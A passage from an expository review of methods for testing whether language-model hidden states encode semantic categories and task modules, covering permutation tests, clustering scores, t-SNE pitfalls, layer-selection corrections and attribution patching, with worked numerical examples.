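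A better test would shuffle items here too, but shuffling the category labels would also remove the correlation between the category matrix and the rival matrices. One solution is to regress the category matrix on the rival matrices, shuffle the rows and columns of the residuals in the same order, and refit the full regression after each shuffle.

Cacioli also tested boundaries that should have no effect. He compared a reference matrix based on magnitude alone with one that added a fixed distance between numbers on opposite sides of a boundary. With the boundary at 10, the second matrix fitted better at every layer he had designated as primary, in all six models. Magnitude alone fitted better when the boundary was at 15, and also when it separated cold from hot temperatures, where the meaning changes but the number of digits doesn't. These controls make it much more likely that the blocks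 on either side of 10 reflect how the numbers are written.

Showing that one reference matrix fits better than another needs a separate test. Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling the labels doesn't work here, because it simulates a case in which neither matrix fits at all. They suggest bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random with replacement, recomputing both correlations, and repeating this many times to see how much the difference between them varies. Some items will appear more than once in a draw, so Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, leave out the entries that compare an item with itself. Counting the layers where one matrix fits better, such as Cacioli's 17 out of 17 for several models, can't replace this test, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so their results aren't independent.

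The most demanding check is to predict similarities between new items. Schiekiera and colleagues split their 5,000 nouns into 4,000 for fitting the regression and 1,000 for testing it. They used only pairs in which both nouns came from the same set. If they had split the pairs at random, dog–cat could have been in the fitting set and dog–horse in the test set, so the test would have reused the vector for "dog". They also computed the average for centring from the 4,000 fitting nouns alone.

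### Clustering without the labels

The tests so far start from known categories. Clustering instead groups the items using only their similarities, and the researcher then compares the groups with the categories. This test is harder to pass because the categories have to be the main pattern in the matrix, not just one of several.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Under a common rule, average linkage, the similarity of two clusters is the average over all pairs with one item in each. For the six words, the merges are:

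| Step | Merge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog with cat | 0.70 |
| 2 | Saw with drill | 0.60 |
| 3 | Horse with dog and cat | 0.45 |
| 4 | Hammer with saw and drill | 0.40 |
| 5 | The animals with the tools | 0.10 |

A tree diagram called a dendrogram shows the whole sequence of merges. Stopping after step 4 leaves two clusters, which match the two categories exactly. The large drop from 0.40 to 0.10 suggests this is a sensible place to stop.

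The silhouette score is a more formal way to choose the number of clusters. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it is close to 1 for an item well inside its cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. With 1 minus the cosine as the distance, horse has a = 0.55 and b = 0.80, so it scores 0.31. The average over all six words is 0.44 with two clusters, 0.32 with three and 0.25 with four, so two is the best choice. If the question is only whether a known set of categories appears, it is simpler to fix the number of clusters at the number of categories in advance. Trying several numbers and keeping the one that best matches the categories uses the labels to choose the clustering, so the match is no longer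 an independent test.

Clustering algorithms return clusters even for items scattered at random, and the silhouette score can't rule this out because it is undefined for a single cluster. Nili and colleagues similarly note that hierarchical clustering assumes some categories exist, though not which ones. Running the whole procedure on artificial vectors with the same overall spread but no groups provides a baseline, which the real silhouette score should clearly exceed. Repeating the clustering with new sentences also helps, because clusters that result from noise usually change.

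### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the clusters match the categories. It counts pairs of items that are together in both groupings and corrects the count for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − expected number) / (maximum number − expected number)

Suppose six tasks form two true groups of three, and the clustering puts one task in the wrong group, giving clusters of four and two. The larger cluster contains all three tasks of one group, which make three pairs, and the smaller one contains two tasks of the other group, which make one pair. So four pairs of tasks are together in both groupings.

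The true groups contain 3 + 3 = 6 pairs and the clusters contain 6 + 1 = 7, out of 15 possible pairs. If the tasks were assigned at random to clusters of these sizes, the expected number of pairs together in both would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The index takes the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum, which is 6.5. Therefore:

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

The clustering has an ARI of only 0.32, even though it placed five of the six tasks correctly. Random assignment to clusters of four and two tasks does equally well 40% of the time, because the smaller cluster only needs to contain two tasks from the same group. The rest of the time, the ARI is −0.22, and the average over all assignments is 0. With so few tasks, an ARI of 0.32 is almost no evidence of a match. As with the other tests, shuffling the labels shows how high the ARI gets by chance. Han and colleagues use the index to score their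 clusters of tasks.

### Misleading pictures

Readers usually see a plot of the matrix before any of these numbers, and the order of its rows can create blocks. Even a matrix of noise shows bright patches along the diagonal when its rows and columns are sorted by similarity. *Letting the neural code speak* warns of a subtler version of this problem, in which researchers sort one matrix by similarity and then look for the same blocks in another matrix with the same order. It is safest to fix the order in advance, such as by category and then alphabetically. A researcher who wants to sort by similarity can determine the order from half of the sentences and plot the matrix from the other half.

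t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting items as points in two dimensions, are designed to keep neighbours together but don't preserve distances. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no cluster structure. t-SNE converts the distance d between two items into an affinity proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of an item's neighbourhood, and then divides by the sum of the item's affinities. Adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change the result, because it multiplies all of an item's affinities by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

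Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, but the t-SNE plots stay the same. A similar shift could easily happen with hidden states, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. A t-SNE plot can also miss clusters. Bergam and colleagues made two clear clusters disappear from the plot by adding a single point at the average of the data.

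Genomics researchers use two-dimensional plots widely but disagree about how much the distortion in them matters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the plots are counterproductive for exploring them. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the plots don't preserve distances but find that they can still preserve neighbours and known classes well enough to be informative. On either view, the gap between two clusters in the plot doesn't measure how separate they are. Such a plot is fine for finding an unexpected group or a mislabelled item, but the evidence for the group should come from the original similarities, through the full matrix, the dendrogram or the silhouette score.

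### Picking the best layer

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to find a match. If there were no effect and the layers were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual probability is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the significance threshold by the number of layers. With 32 layers, the threshold becomes 0.05/32 = 0.0016, and 12 items in two equal groups can't produce a p-value that low even with perfect blocks. Yuan and Su and Cacioli use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the layers that count as significant. A third option is to apply each shuffle of the labels to all the layers at once and record the highest correlation at any layer. Comparing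 the maximum for the real labels with these shuffled maxima gives a single p-value that accounts for searching across layers and for the similarity between them.

None of these corrections fixes the exaggerated effect size, so researchers should still choose the layer on one set of items and test it on another. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Schütt and colleagues recommend it whenever a researcher fits part of a reference matrix to the data. Cross-validation needs at least six items, because a test set must have at least three to give more than one similarity to correlate. Instead of choosing a layer, Schiekiera and colleagues report the lowest, highest and average correlation across layers for each model.

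Researchers often search over more than layers. Trying three similarity measures and two token positions at each of 32 layers produces 192 matrices. The correction should take each shuffle's maximum over all 192, including the ones that don't appear in the paper.

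## Do the matrices recover semantic categories?

Language models group everyday words roughly as people do, and far better than chance. The evidence is weaker for finer structure, such as which birds count as most typical. For broad categories, such as scientific topics, much of the evidence comes from classifiers instead of similarity matrices. A classifier can find a category in vectors whose similarity matrix shows no visible pattern, so the two kinds of result should be considered separately.

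### Everyday categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It compared more than 40 models, from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with human categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. The researchers put each item into the sentence "This is a {word}." and averaged the hidden states over the item's tokens. They then grouped the items with k-means clustering, which assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories.

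Their main score is adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing an item's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its category. The adjusted version corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted Rand index:

AMI = (I − expected I) / (average entropy of the two groupings − expected I)

The adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. In the example above, where one of six tasks is in the wrong cluster and the ARI is 0.32, the AMI is 0.36.

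At each model's best layer, the average AMI was about 0.55. Clustering 550 items from ten equal categories would give about that score if each cluster drew 78% of its items from one category and the rest evenly from the other nine. So the match is far from perfect, but most items are grouped with others from their category. Choosing the best layer on the same items inflates the score, though probably not by much with this many items. The scores barely changed when the researchers restarted the clustering from different random centres.

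Large models had no advantage in English. BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, came close to the best layers of recent LLMs. Simple statistics of word use are enough to produce human-like clusters of everyday nouns, so we learn little about what is special in an LLM by finding those clusters there.

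When Shani and colleagues machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did match the categories better than smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to the small share of non-English text in training, which larger models may make better use of.

The results for input embeddings, the vectors before the first layer, are harder to trust. The paper gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for them, but no individual score in its detailed table exceeds 0.29, and most scores for recent LLMs are below 0.10. The table also has negative values for normalized mutual information, which is never negative, so the table may contain an error. Until someone resolves this, we can't say how much of the grouping is already present in the embeddings and how much the layers add.

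### Typical and untypical members

People rate some members of a category as more typical than others, such as a robin over a penguin as an example of a bird. Shani and colleagues tested whether models reflect this. They took the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with human typicality ratings. The table gives some of the rank correlations. "Best layer" means the layer with the highest AMI.

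| Vectors | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, input embeddings | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, input embeddings | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best layer | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, input embeddings | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
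| Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With 48 items, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant, so we can't tell a weak relation from none in the first column. In the larger sets, the relation is weak and positive for most LLMs and clearly stronger for Word2Vec and GloVe.

Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that best separate categories preserve less of their internal structure. BERT fits that pattern, but among the decoder models, the class that includes nearly all current LLMs, the correlation on the 552-item set rises from the input embeddings to the best layer about as often as it falls.

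It is also unclear what the correlations measure. The method section describes the cosine with the category name, but the table captions describe the cosine with the centre of the cluster. These can differ a lot, because "bird" is more general and more frequent than the names of most birds, so its vector need not lie in the middle of theirs. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. If so, a positive correlation would mean that less typical items tend to be closer to the centre, unless the researchers reversed one of the scales.

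Even if the weak correlation is correct, it wouldn't show that the models lack information about typicality. Anisotropy can distort the raw cosines in this test more than the Euclidean distances that k-means uses. Schiekiera and colleagues, who centred their vectors, found that similarities within a semantic class tracked the models' own word associations. The structure inside categories is therefore meaningful, but it may not reflect typicality.

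The paper's broader claim is that LLMs compress meaning more aggressively than people. To test this, it scores a grouping C of items X as

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

where lower is better. The first term is the number of bits that the groups provide about which item is which. For K groups of equal size it is log₂ K. The second term measures how spread out the groups are, in the model's own vector space. In the experiments β is 1.

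K-means clusters scored lower (better) than human categories at every number of clusters tested, which Shani and colleagues interpret as a difference in strategy between models and people. But k-means is designed to minimize the second term of the score. With the same number of groups, the human categories could score better only if k-means got stuck in a poor solution or if the human categories were much more uneven in size, which lowers the first term. Rosch's own grouping would probably also score worse than k-means in any vector space where it wasn't the optimum, including one built from human similarity ratings. A fairer comparison would score both groupings in a space that neither of them came from.

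### When the structure appears in training

Researchers can repeat these tests at different stages of training when a model's intermediate checkpoints are published. Papadimitriou and Prince applied RSA to the input and output embeddings of 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings for word pairs, came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Correlations with grammatical categories, such as part of speech and classes of verbs that take the same kinds of object, peaked at around 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. OLMo behaved similarly, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising.

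The embeddings also capture similarity better than relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but very different. At the end of training, Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings for pairs chosen to test similarity and at only 0.21 for pairs chosen to test relatedness. GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Similarity is closer than relatedness to shared category membership, so LLM embeddings should give cleaner blocks for vehicles and animals than for themes such as driving or farming.

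Among the 1,000 most common words, only the embeddings of the top 100 ended up in an arrangement unrelated to their random starting values, so some of the similarity between the other words is left over from those values. Words of similar frequency rank also moved closer together throughout training, long after the correlations with meaning had levelled off. A category of common words and a category of rare ones may therefore form separate blocks in the matrix because of frequency alone, so the categories being compared should be matched for frequency as well as length.

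Frequency doesn't explain all of the later changes. Between step 20,000 and the end, the pairs that moved closest together were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what those words mean, since a noun and its plural mean almost the same thing.

Shani and colleagues tracked the hidden states of OLMo-7B over 57 checkpoints. The best layer's AMI rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. During training, the best layer moved from 29 to 23. This suggests that clusters in the hidden states take longer to form than similarities in the embeddings, although word-pair ratings and cluster scores are too different to compare their timing directly.

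### Hierarchies and right angles

Categories also contain other categories. A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues looked for this nesting in the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector with the last hidden state. Park and colleagues measured angles with their causal inner product, which in practice amounts to whitening the output vectors with their covariance over the whole vocabulary. According to the summary in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), the model represents hierarchical concepts in approximately orthogonal subspaces. For example, the difference between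 the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is nearly at right angles to the vector for "animal".

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, asks whether random or shuffled concepts would give the same orthogonality. A short calculation shows why this is a serious question. Let p be the average vector of n animal words, and let c be the average of m words drawn from them at random. The expected value of c is p, so

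expected (c − p) · p = 0

A random set of animals should therefore produce the same right angle as the mammals do. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions, so the cosine between c − p and p is usually within 0.03 of zero in 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues estimate concept vectors with a more elaborate method than plain averaging, but this calculation shows that right angles alone are weak evidence for a hierarchy.

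The length of the step is more informative. If the animal words have variance σ² (their average squared distance from p), the expected squared length of the step to a random subset is

σ² (n − m) / (m (n − 1))

For a random subset of 25 out of 100 animals, the expected squared distance between the subset's mean and the mean of all 100 is about 0.03σ², where σ² is the total variance of the animal vectors. If mammals share something that other animals lack, the squared distance from the "animal" mean to the "mammal" mean should be larger than that. The direction from one mean to the other should also be roughly the same for two separate halves of the mammals. Random subsets would fail both tests.

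Park and colleagues' method applies only to the unembedding and to single-token concepts. Sakata and colleagues extended the search to intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". They built hierarchies for locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms, with chains such as Osaka → Japan → Eastern Asia → Asia. They kept only the relations that a model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the results concern how models represent relations they can identify correctly.

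Their method estimates a linear map from the hidden state of a child, such as "Osaka" in a prompt like "Osaka is part of", to the later representation of its parent, "Japan". Inverting the map turns each parent into a direction in the space of the children's hidden states. The method predicts the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. The researchers trained the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

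They compared this method with two simpler ones. One uses the average hidden state of a parent's children as its direction. The other is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between groups. Because an SVM can't predict labels that are missing from its training data, they included part of the test set in that data. The table shows the share of children assigned to the right parent in Llama 3.1 8B.

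| Method | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Inverted linear map | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The first row matters most for similarity matrices, because they usually compare averages of a category's members. Averaging did worst in every domain, even though the other methods show that the hidden states contain much more information about the parent. The directions that identify the parent presumably account for only part of the variation, and an average weights all directions equally. Centring might have narrowed the gap, since a direction common to all the children adds a similar amount to every dot product.

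The learned map does best with only about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000. This helps explain why full-length averages do poorly, since most of the dimensions they include contribute nothing to the distinction.

Sakata and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's output by editing the child's hidden state at every layer, subtracting the true parent's direction and adding another parent's. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35 to 67% of the edits succeeded, depending on the domain, compared with 5 to 42% when the edits used averages of children instead. Changing Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player worked, but changing LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player didn't. A direction can identify a category without having much influence on the model's answer. In Qwen3 14B, the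 largest of the four models, the method still identified 58 to 90% of the parents on a shared test set, but only 12 to 55% of the edits succeeded.

Maps trained on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits based on them mostly failed. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace, and ask whether these subspaces have similar internal arrangements. Ordinary RSA can't test this because no city corresponds to a particular athlete, so they use persistent homology, which links points within a given distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters and loops appear and disappear. The difference between two domains' records is one entry in a domain-by-domain matrix.

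The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. This fits the idea that hierarchies share a shape, but some of their similarity may come from shared processing. Their vectors had passed through the inverted maps, been averaged by parent and been scaled to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the hidden states. A hierarchy with shuffled parents, sent through the same steps, would be a better baseline.

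### Topics, and why separable doesn't mean grouped

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied broader categories. They gave 11 models abstracts of scientific papers from six fields: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics. They represented each abstract by the hidden state just before the model would start to write. Within a field, fewer than 10% of the dimensions often covered 90% of the variance.

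For each of the 15 pairs of fields, the researchers then used an SVM to test whether a flat boundary could separate the abstracts without error.

| Model | Hidden-state size | Pairs separated perfectly | Average accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 14 of 15 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 of 15 | 99.7% |
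| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 of 15 | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 of 15 | 96.7% |

In a space with enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two sets of points, whatever they mean. For random labels in 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a perfect boundary falls to one half at about 8,200 points and drops quickly beyond that. Saglam and colleagues used up to 20,000 abstracts per field and left out fields with fewer than 4,000, so chance can't easily explain perfect separation in the larger sets. But comparing models is harder, because the larger models have more dimensions, which makes a perfect boundary easier to find even if they don't represent the topics more clearly. The models' average accuracies differ much less than their counts of perfectly separated pairs.

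None of this shows that the topics would form blocks in a similarity matrix. Imagine two topics that differ in a single direction, with every abstract at +5 for one topic and −5 for the other. The remaining 4,095 coordinates contain independent noise with variance 1. A classifier that reads only the informative direction is always right. For the cosine, the squared length of each vector is about 25 + 4,095 = 4,120, so the expected values are

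same topic: 25 / 4,120 = 0.006
different topics: −25 / 4,120 = −0.006

The noise makes individual cosines vary by about ±0.016, which is more than the difference between the average same-topic and different-topic cosines, so the matrix would look random even though the topics are perfectly separable. Averaging the abstracts within each topic makes the categories visible. With 1,000 abstracts in each average, the noise contributes only about 4 to the squared length, and two averages from the same topic have an expected cosine of 25/29, or 0.86. A matrix of topic averages can therefore have clear blocks even when a matrix of single abstracts from the same data has none.

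Real topics probably differ in many directions and are easier to see than in this example. Still, a high classifier score shows only that some direction carries the category, while a blocky matrix shows that the category accounts for a noticeable share of the overall variation.

Classifiers also detect differences that have nothing to do with topic. Saglam and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models the same questions with and without an added 15-token sentence asking them to think step by step. In two of the three question sets, the two versions were perfectly separable at all 12 layers tested in every model. Separability was more common here than between scientific fields. A perfect boundary between two topics could therefore also rest on a small but consistent difference in style.

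To check the role of vocabulary, the researchers masked the rarer words in the abstracts, which are likely to be technical terms, and gradually raised the threshold to include more common ones. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable at a threshold of 10%. Other closely related pairs of fields could still be separated with high accuracy up to a threshold of 50 or 60%, so a few keywords can't account for the result. Differences in phrasing between fields could still explain it.

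Hidden states for prompts from a safety dataset also reflect a mixture of form and content. Direct requests ask for something openly, while adversarial ones wrap it in a story or another disguise. Either kind can be harmful or harmless. In all four models, the last layer separated harmful direct requests from harmless ones, and direct requests from adversarial ones, but it did not perfectly separate harmful adversarial requests from harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between harmless direct requests and adversarial ones was 1.02 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.61 between harmless and harmful direct requests, so framing moved the hidden states further than harmfulness did. Yuan and Su similarly found that the form of a prompt outweighed its reasoning concept.

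### Kinds of task

If the categories are tasks, some may become recognizable earlier in the network than others. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained linear classifiers at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, using 215 prompts from 16 categories. The classifiers could identify some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. The models also differed, with accuracy dropping in the late layers of Mistral-7B.

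The exact order of the categories depended heavily on how the activations were preprocessed. Bouwens standardized them by default. The order correlated with this default at only 0.287 when the analysis used raw activations, and at 0.101 when it scaled each vector to length 1. With 16 categories, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so neither figure is distinguishable from no agreement. Bouwens therefore reports only broad phases (early, middle and late) and doesn't claim to have found a causal mechanism.

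This matters for similarity matrices because cosine similarity also scales every vector to length 1. A task may form a block at a different layer from the one where a classifier on standardized activations first recognizes it. With about 13 prompts per category, it is also hard to rule out that shared wording makes some categories easy to recognize in early layers.

### Agreement between models

Researchers can also test for semantic structure by checking whether two models arrange the same concepts similarly. Son and colleagues did this with SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired the features whose activations correlated most strongly across the two models, then compared the arrangement of the paired features' directions using RSA and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA discards directions that explain little variance, then finds combinations of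 coordinates in one model that correlate with combinations in the other, so it ignores linear stretching that RSA would count as a difference.

The best SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, while the highest RSA score was only 0.22. Randomly paired features scored below 0.04 on SVCCA, so the match is real, but it is mostly in what a linear transformation can recover and much less in the similarities themselves. In the same way, a classifier can recover categories that a similarity matrix doesn't clearly show.

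Schiekiera and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.74, between one model's noun similarities and the average of the others, but the two studies compare different things. Hidden states of nouns combine many features, and the strongest can dominate their similarities. Single feature directions tend to be nearly orthogonal, which leaves little variation in their similarities for RSA to match.

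Son and colleagues also selected features by concept, using lists of keywords from GPT-4o and a lexical database. Features for emotion and time words together had an SVCCA score of 0.62, compared with 0.13 after shuffling. Nature and people scored 0.63, against 0.17. But country and people scored only 0.03, below the shuffled baseline of 0.13. The researchers suggest that countries and people are a less natural combination for a model to learn. The choice of layers could also explain the low score, because they compared layer 10 in both models for the first two pairs, but layers 10 and 19 for country and people. Testing all three pairs at the same layers would show which explanation is right.

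### Which distinctions appear, and at what depth

The studies support some distinctions much better than others, and they often disagree about the layer.

| Distinction | Evidence | Where it is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories (birds, furniture) | Reliable in clusters, with many items misplaced | Usually middle to late layers |
| Same meaning in different words | Reliable in nearest neighbours | Central layers in most models tested |
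| Scientific fields | Reliable with a classifier, but not shown as blocks | Usually the last layers |
| Parent of a known entity | Good with a learned map, much weaker with category averages | Intermediate layers |
| Typical and untypical members | Weak for most LLMs | No consistent layer |
| Reasoning concept across prompt forms | Weak, because form dominates | Varies between models |
| Order in which tasks become recognizable | Not reliable | Depends on preprocessing |

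Even for everyday nouns, it isn't settled at what depth semantic structure is clearest. In the fully trained OLMo-7B, clusters matched human categories best at layer 23 of 32, whereas Bogdan's classifiers recognized properties of single objects best in the first quarter of a smaller Llama model. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, the best layer was much deeper with natural sentences than with fixed prompts. These differences in depth are as large as those researchers often interpret as stages of processing.

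Results can also differ between neighbouring layers. In the Gemma models that Saglam and colleagues tested, accuracy for scientific fields rose and fell in a sawtooth from layer to layer. Gemma's layers alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to a limited window, which the researchers suspect causes the pattern. A study that sampled every second layer of such a model could measure only the peaks or only the troughs.

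## Finding modules by comparing the neurons that tasks use

A similarity matrix of hidden states doesn't show which neurons produced it, so researchers looking for modules can instead list the neurons a model relies on for each task and compare the lists. If addition and multiplication share many neurons, and grammar relies on few of those, the shared neurons are candidates for an arithmetic module.

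### A forerunner in small networks

In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues grouped units by task in networks much simpler than LLMs. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input in steps and feed their activity back in at each one, on 20 tasks from animal experiments. Some tasks required a response in the direction of a stimulus, and others required one in the opposite direction or after a delay. Each network had 256 recurrent units and a separate input that signalled the current task.

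For each unit and task, they computed the variance of the unit's response across the task's stimuli. They divided each unit's 20 variances, one per task, by the largest of them, then grouped the units with k-means. In one network they found about 15 clusters, each selective mainly in a subset of the tasks.

They then silenced groups of units to see what the network could no longer do. Two of the tasks presented two kinds of stimulus but required a decision about only one. Silencing one group of units made the network fail when the decision was about the first kind, but left its other decisions intact. Silencing another group impaired all the decision tasks. The groups therefore matched processing steps shared by several tasks better than single tasks.

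Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. With functions that keep growing as the input grows, such as softplus, over 80% of the networks had more than five clusters. With functions that level off, such as tanh, about 80% had only two, the minimum the method allowed.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeated this comparison with 11 tasks, using a measure that compares a unit's variance in two tasks, A and B:

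FTV = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. A unit counts as specialized if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other. For one pair of unrelated tasks, 74% of units in softplus networks were specialized, compared with 30% in tanh networks. Both kinds of network were more than 95% accurate on every task, so specialized units were not necessary for good performance.

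*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports, in contrast, that modular organization in networks trained on 15 tasks did not depend on the activation function. It computed the variance separately for each period of a task, such as seeing a stimulus and then remembering it, which may reveal specialization that a single variance for the whole task would hide. A network could also separate two functions while spreading each over many units, and comparing single units would not reveal that separation.

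Variance also measures only a unit's activity. A unit can respond differently to every stimulus without affecting the answer, so more recent work on LLMs estimates each unit's effect on the answer instead.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues chose their tasks to match four networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so the assignment of tasks to domains is itself a hypothesis. Each task consists of minimal pairs, in which a small change to the input changes the correct answer.

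| Domain | Tasks | Original input and answer | Alternative input and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" → "stand" | "The actress" → "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 (9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code and algorithms) | 132 − 129 → 3 | 130 − 129 → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Hollow rubber duck in a bath → floats | Heavy iron chain in a pool → sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition → joyful | Ali lost the competition → sad |

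The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs that it answered correctly in both versions, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of the pairs (guessing would give 25%). Both versions of a pair also had to have the same number of tokens.

Comparing the two versions in each pair removes much of the prompt template's influence, because a neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation in both. But the comparison can also exclude neurons that matter for the reasoning. In one physical task, the original asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the alternative asks which is harder. A neuron that responds to the brick being more stackable would be equally active in both versions, so the method would miss it and instead find neurons that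 respond to "easier" or "harder", or to the resulting answer. Several logic tasks have the same problem because they only replace "Which is right?" with "Which is wrong?".

### Scoring all the neurons at once

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to replace its activation on the original input with its activation on the alternative input and see how the answer changes. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 27,648 neurons each, or about 1.8 million neurons, so this would take 1.8 million runs for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each input and one gradient computation. The score of a neuron is

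score = (z_original − z_alternative) × (∂m/∂z)

where z is the neuron's activation and m is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one, measured as the difference between their logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which m changes with z. If it is 0.4 and the two activations differ by 2, replacing one with the other should change m by about 0.8.

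The table shows four invented neurons for the pair "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", where the original answer is "are".

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Neuron B responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb. C affects the verb but responds the same way to "keys" and "key". D is more active for the singular and makes "are" less likely, so its lower activation on the original input helps the model answer correctly.

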